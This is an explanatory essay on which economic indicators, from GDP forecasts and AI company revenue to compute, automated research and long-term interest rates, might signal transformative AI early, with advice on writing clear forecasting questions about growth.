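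The expert samples are small. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished a survey that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among the participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that a few of the participants who expected the fastest growth doubted American GDP would remain relevant. They wondered whether it would include production in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

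### Prediction questions about growth

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect much more growth from AI. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) asks when world output will first be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. In November 2025, the median answer of 114 forecasters was January 2055. In October 2025, 174 forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed.

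*Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) uses a lower threshold of one doubling within four years at some point before 2050. In October 2025, 92 forecasters gave this a 43% chance. On the site's version of Christiano's test, 222 forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance.

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and their forecasts can be inconsistent across questions. On the 30% question, forecasters gave at least a 25% chance of a year with growth that fast before the end of 2035. Yet in December 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave the economist an 84% chance of winning a bet that no such year will come before 2043. That implies only about a 16% chance of such a year, even though the bet allows seven more years for it to happen.

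Forecasts of growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI) have a similar problem. In late 2025, the median forecast from 65 forecasters was that world output would be 25% above any earlier year's about 3.4 years after AGI. In July 2026, the median forecast from 35 forecasters on Metaculus was average growth of only 7.4% a year five years after AGI. Both medians could be right if output jumped once and growth then slowed, but the two groups more likely have different views.

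The median date for transformative AI is much earlier than the date for 30% growth. In February 2026, the median on *When will we have transformative AI?* (Aldred and Barnett, 2023) was May 2040. This suggests that many forecasters expect 30% growth to come long after transformative AI, or not at all. But the 30% question may stay open until its scheduled resolution date in 2201, so the people answering it have little reason to be careful.

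### How much of the work AI could do

Tom Davidson looked for a measure that would change earlier than GDP. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls economic growth a lagging indicator of AI's abilities. In his model, even an infinite amount of AI thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stayed fixed.

His alternative is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate a task within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

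He chose 20% of work because a single success such as driverless cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that could do a fifth of their work could add about $10 trillion a year.

In work published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If people did all the research, it would grow about threefold a year, and the increase would take eight years. If AI sped up research and investment, it would take five. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs lowers the median to three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the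 economy.

He gave a 10% chance that the interval would be under four months and a 10% chance that it would be over 20 years. That range is too wide for planning, but the definition is useful without the forecast because it separates what AI could do from what firms and governments let it do.

Nobody publishes the share of tasks that AI could automate. In 2023 Davidson inferred from estimates of the AI market that the share was below 1%. More recently, SemiAnalysis estimated that AI could do or substantially assist with work that earns Americans $1.5 trillion in wages. That is roughly a tenth of what American workers earn, but it includes tasks in which people still do much of the work, so the share AI could automate must be lower.

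The weights will also become outdated. If AI takes over email and people spend the time on new work, the 2020 weights will still include email but not the new work.

### Revenue and share prices

AI companies' revenue moves earlier than GDP because it starts from a very small base. A company can triple its sales while adding a tiny fraction of a percent to national output. Revenue also provides evidence that customers find a system useful, which a benchmark score can't. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to the figure Cunningham and colleagues used.

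*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that a growth trend proves little without an account of what causes it and whether the cause will last. An industry with sales of $100 billion that tripled every year would sell more than $200 trillion after seven years, far more than the world now produces. By the same extrapolation, a car that keeps accelerating would eventually pass the speed of light. The essay also points out that AI with narrow abilities could make a lot of money, so high revenue doesn't show that general AI is near.

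Companies often announce annualised revenue, which is one recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so a good month inflates it. Adding companies' revenues together can count money twice, for example when an app developer pays most of its subscription revenue to the company whose model it uses. Falling prices have the opposite effect, making revenue understate growth in the use of AI. If the price of AI halves and people use 50% more of it, revenue falls by a quarter.

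A comment published with *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggests that the share prices of companies such as Google might rise before output does, because investors anticipate windfalls.

However, share prices also depend on interest rates. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $20 billion next year and its profits to grow by 3% a year forever. If they require a return of 8%, the company is worth 20 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $400 billion. If interest rates rise and they require 9%, it is worth $333 billion, a sixth less, even though their expectations about AI have not changed.

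Investors also care only about profits they expect to keep. Competition could make very capable AI cheap and its makers unprofitable, and a shareholder gains nothing from correctly predicting a catastrophe. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 is by itself weak evidence about what the next models will do.

### Computing and electricity

Companies order chips and apply for grid connections well before they use them, so data centre plans can give a year or more of warning. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing capacity rose tenfold between 2023 and 2025, which is a much clearer sign of change than anything in the GDP figures for those years.

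But computing is only an input. Davidson's effective compute for the largest training run is

quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose spending doubles in a year, chips deliver a third more computing per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then rises eightfold, and at that rate the 10,000-fold increase in Davidson's calculation would take about four and a half years. A forecaster who tracked only electricity use would miss the better algorithms, which contribute more to the rise than spending or chips.

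New data centres may also stand partly idle if demand is lower than expected. Electricity data rarely distinguish training a new model from answering questions with an old one, a distinction that matters for predicting the next model.

World energy use is a poorer guide. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when it will exceed every earlier year by 30% was August 2073, 18 years after the equivalent date for GDP. Many forecasters therefore seem to expect an output boom that needs little extra energy.

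### Automated research

If AI speeds up its own development, the first signs should appear inside AI companies. Several now publish relevant figures, such as Anthropic's survey of staff productivity and the share of research computing that OpenAI devotes to internal coding by AI.

Companies choose these measures themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them. A company may want to appear close to a breakthrough when it is raising money, or far from one when it fears regulation.

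The figures also mostly describe activity rather than results. Demirer and his colleagues found that in programming, AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases, and research could follow the same pattern. If AI made half of a project's work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast.

Forecasters would do better to measure whether AI is improving faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched the best human researchers at various tasks by 2027. At that threshold, each year would bring as much improvement as the nearly three years from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The study also asked whether this speedup would have extreme effects, such as world energy use halving or doubling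 in a year.

This threshold gives a late warning, because people can confirm a tripling only after it has lasted some months. By then AI companies may have systems that the public hasn't seen.

### Long-term interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) should rise if people expect transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead, have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. When people save less and borrow more, rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

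A standard formula combines the two motives:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2% and nobody expects a catastrophe, *r* is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise *r* to 11%. A 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, with expected growth still at 2%, would raise it to 5%.

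Investors are unlikely to be certain of either. Suppose they see a 30% chance that, before a 30-year bond is repaid, they will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. They should pay about 30% less for the bond, which raises its yield by about 1.2 percentage points a year. The result is the same however the 30% is divided between death and riches.

Interest rates have an advantage over GDP because they could rise before a catastrophe even if growth remained ordinary. But nobody could tell from the rate alone whether investors expected a boom or a disaster.

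In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) compared American bond yields before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields moved noticeably, but on average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. This was true of ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds.

In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall in bond yields around a major AI release means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. They may still have considered the new AI model useful but expected a better one. There have also been few major releases, and other news moves bond yields in the same weeks.

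People might also respond to AI in ways the simple formula leaves out. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates. If most of the gains go to a few owners who save much of their income, rates may stay low through a boom. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, often by more than the 1.2 points in the example. Investors who expect a catastrophe have little reason to bet on it, because they would have to collect and spend their winnings before it comes.

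### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | What it tracks | How early it moves | Who reports it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | Output, at the prices buyers pay | Late, after wide adoption | Statistical agencies | Revisions, and the productivity J-curve |
| Share of tasks AI could automate | AI's abilities across the economy | Before adoption | Nobody regularly | Task weights go out of date |
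| AI company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Before GDP | Companies, and the press | Double counting and falling prices |
| AI company valuations | Profits that investors expect | Possibly years ahead | Stock markets, and private investors | Interest rates, competition and fashion |
| Computing and electricity | Capacity to train and run AI | A year or more ahead | Companies, grid operators and researchers | Misses better algorithms and includes idle chips |
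| Automated research | AI's help in building better AI | Possibly before new products | AI companies | Activity may rise without faster progress |
| Long-term real interest rates | Expected growth and expected catastrophe | Possibly years ahead | Bond markets | Other causes, and investors who ignore AI |

Several of these indicators share causes, so agreement among them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Investor enthusiasm would raise valuations and pay for more chips, and start-ups would spend some of the money on AI companies' products, raising those companies' revenue. Agreement between reports of faster research and rising scores on independent tests would be stronger evidence, because investors can't produce either simply by spending more.

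### Writing a question about growth

A forecasting question about AI and GDP should specify the country. A boom in one country can be hard to see in world output, and growth in a small country may reflect only where companies put their data centres. If the question runs for decades, its writer should also state how it will be resolved if the country breaks up or its statistical agency closes.

Forecasting questions also need to specify the index and the period. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question on whether American nominal GDP in 2035 will be at least twice its 2025 level. It specifies that BEA's first annual estimate will settle it. But because nominal GDP includes inflation, real growth of 2.5% a year and inflation of about 4.6% would be enough for a "yes" even if AI contributed nothing to growth. Real GDP avoids this problem. Trammell objects that it depends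 on the order in which goods appear, but naming the index at least ensures that everyone is predicting the same number.

A forecasting question based on quarterly growth can be resolved by a brief rebound from a recession. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, copied from Metaculus, originally asked whether growth in any quarter before 2030 would exceed an annual rate of 13.4%. In February 2019 the criterion became growth above 8.7% over a full year. The third quarter of 2020 would have met the original criterion, because the economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30% as businesses reopened after lockdowns, though output was still below its level before the pandemic.

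A forecasting question should also specify which revision of the GDP data counts. Manifold's *Will US Real GDP accelerate dramatically over 2023-2026?* asks whether output in the last quarter of 2026 will be at least 21.55% higher than four years earlier, equivalent to growth of 5% a year. It links to the exact data series but sets no date for reading it, and BEA can revise the figures for both the starting and final quarters. The omission hardly matters here, since traders gave a "yes" only a 4% chance in April 2026, but a close result could be disputed for years.

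A forecast that depends on regulation needs a condition that outsiders can check, such as "if no federal law in force on 31 December 2028 bars American firms from using such systems". A lawyer could determine whether that condition was met, whereas people would argue over a broader one such as "if regulation is light". Local planning rules and professional licences may still hold growth back, so a question about housing or medicine needs its own condition.

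Forecasters who ask about growth should also ask, in a separately worded question, what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Much of that 69-year difference may come from how long respondents expect adoption to take.

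Forecasters who are asked only about growth can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely very capable AI is and how it would affect growth. Suppose two forecasters both think growth of at least 5% has a 2% chance without such AI. The first gives such AI a 40% chance and thinks it would raise the chance of that growth to 25%. The second gives it only a 12% chance but thinks it would raise the chance of that growth to 80%. Both would put the overall chance of growth of at least 5% at about 11%.

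A better question might be whether US real GDP in 2030 will be at least 5% above its level in every earlier year, according to the chained-dollar figures in BEA's 2031 annual update. Forecasters would answer it twice, once assuming that an expert panel finds at the end of 2028 that AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs as cheaply and reliably as a person, and once assuming that the panel finds that it can't. Both versions would include the legal condition. If forecasters also gave their probability for the panel's verdict, they would have every number needed to apply Bayes' rule before the growth figures come out.
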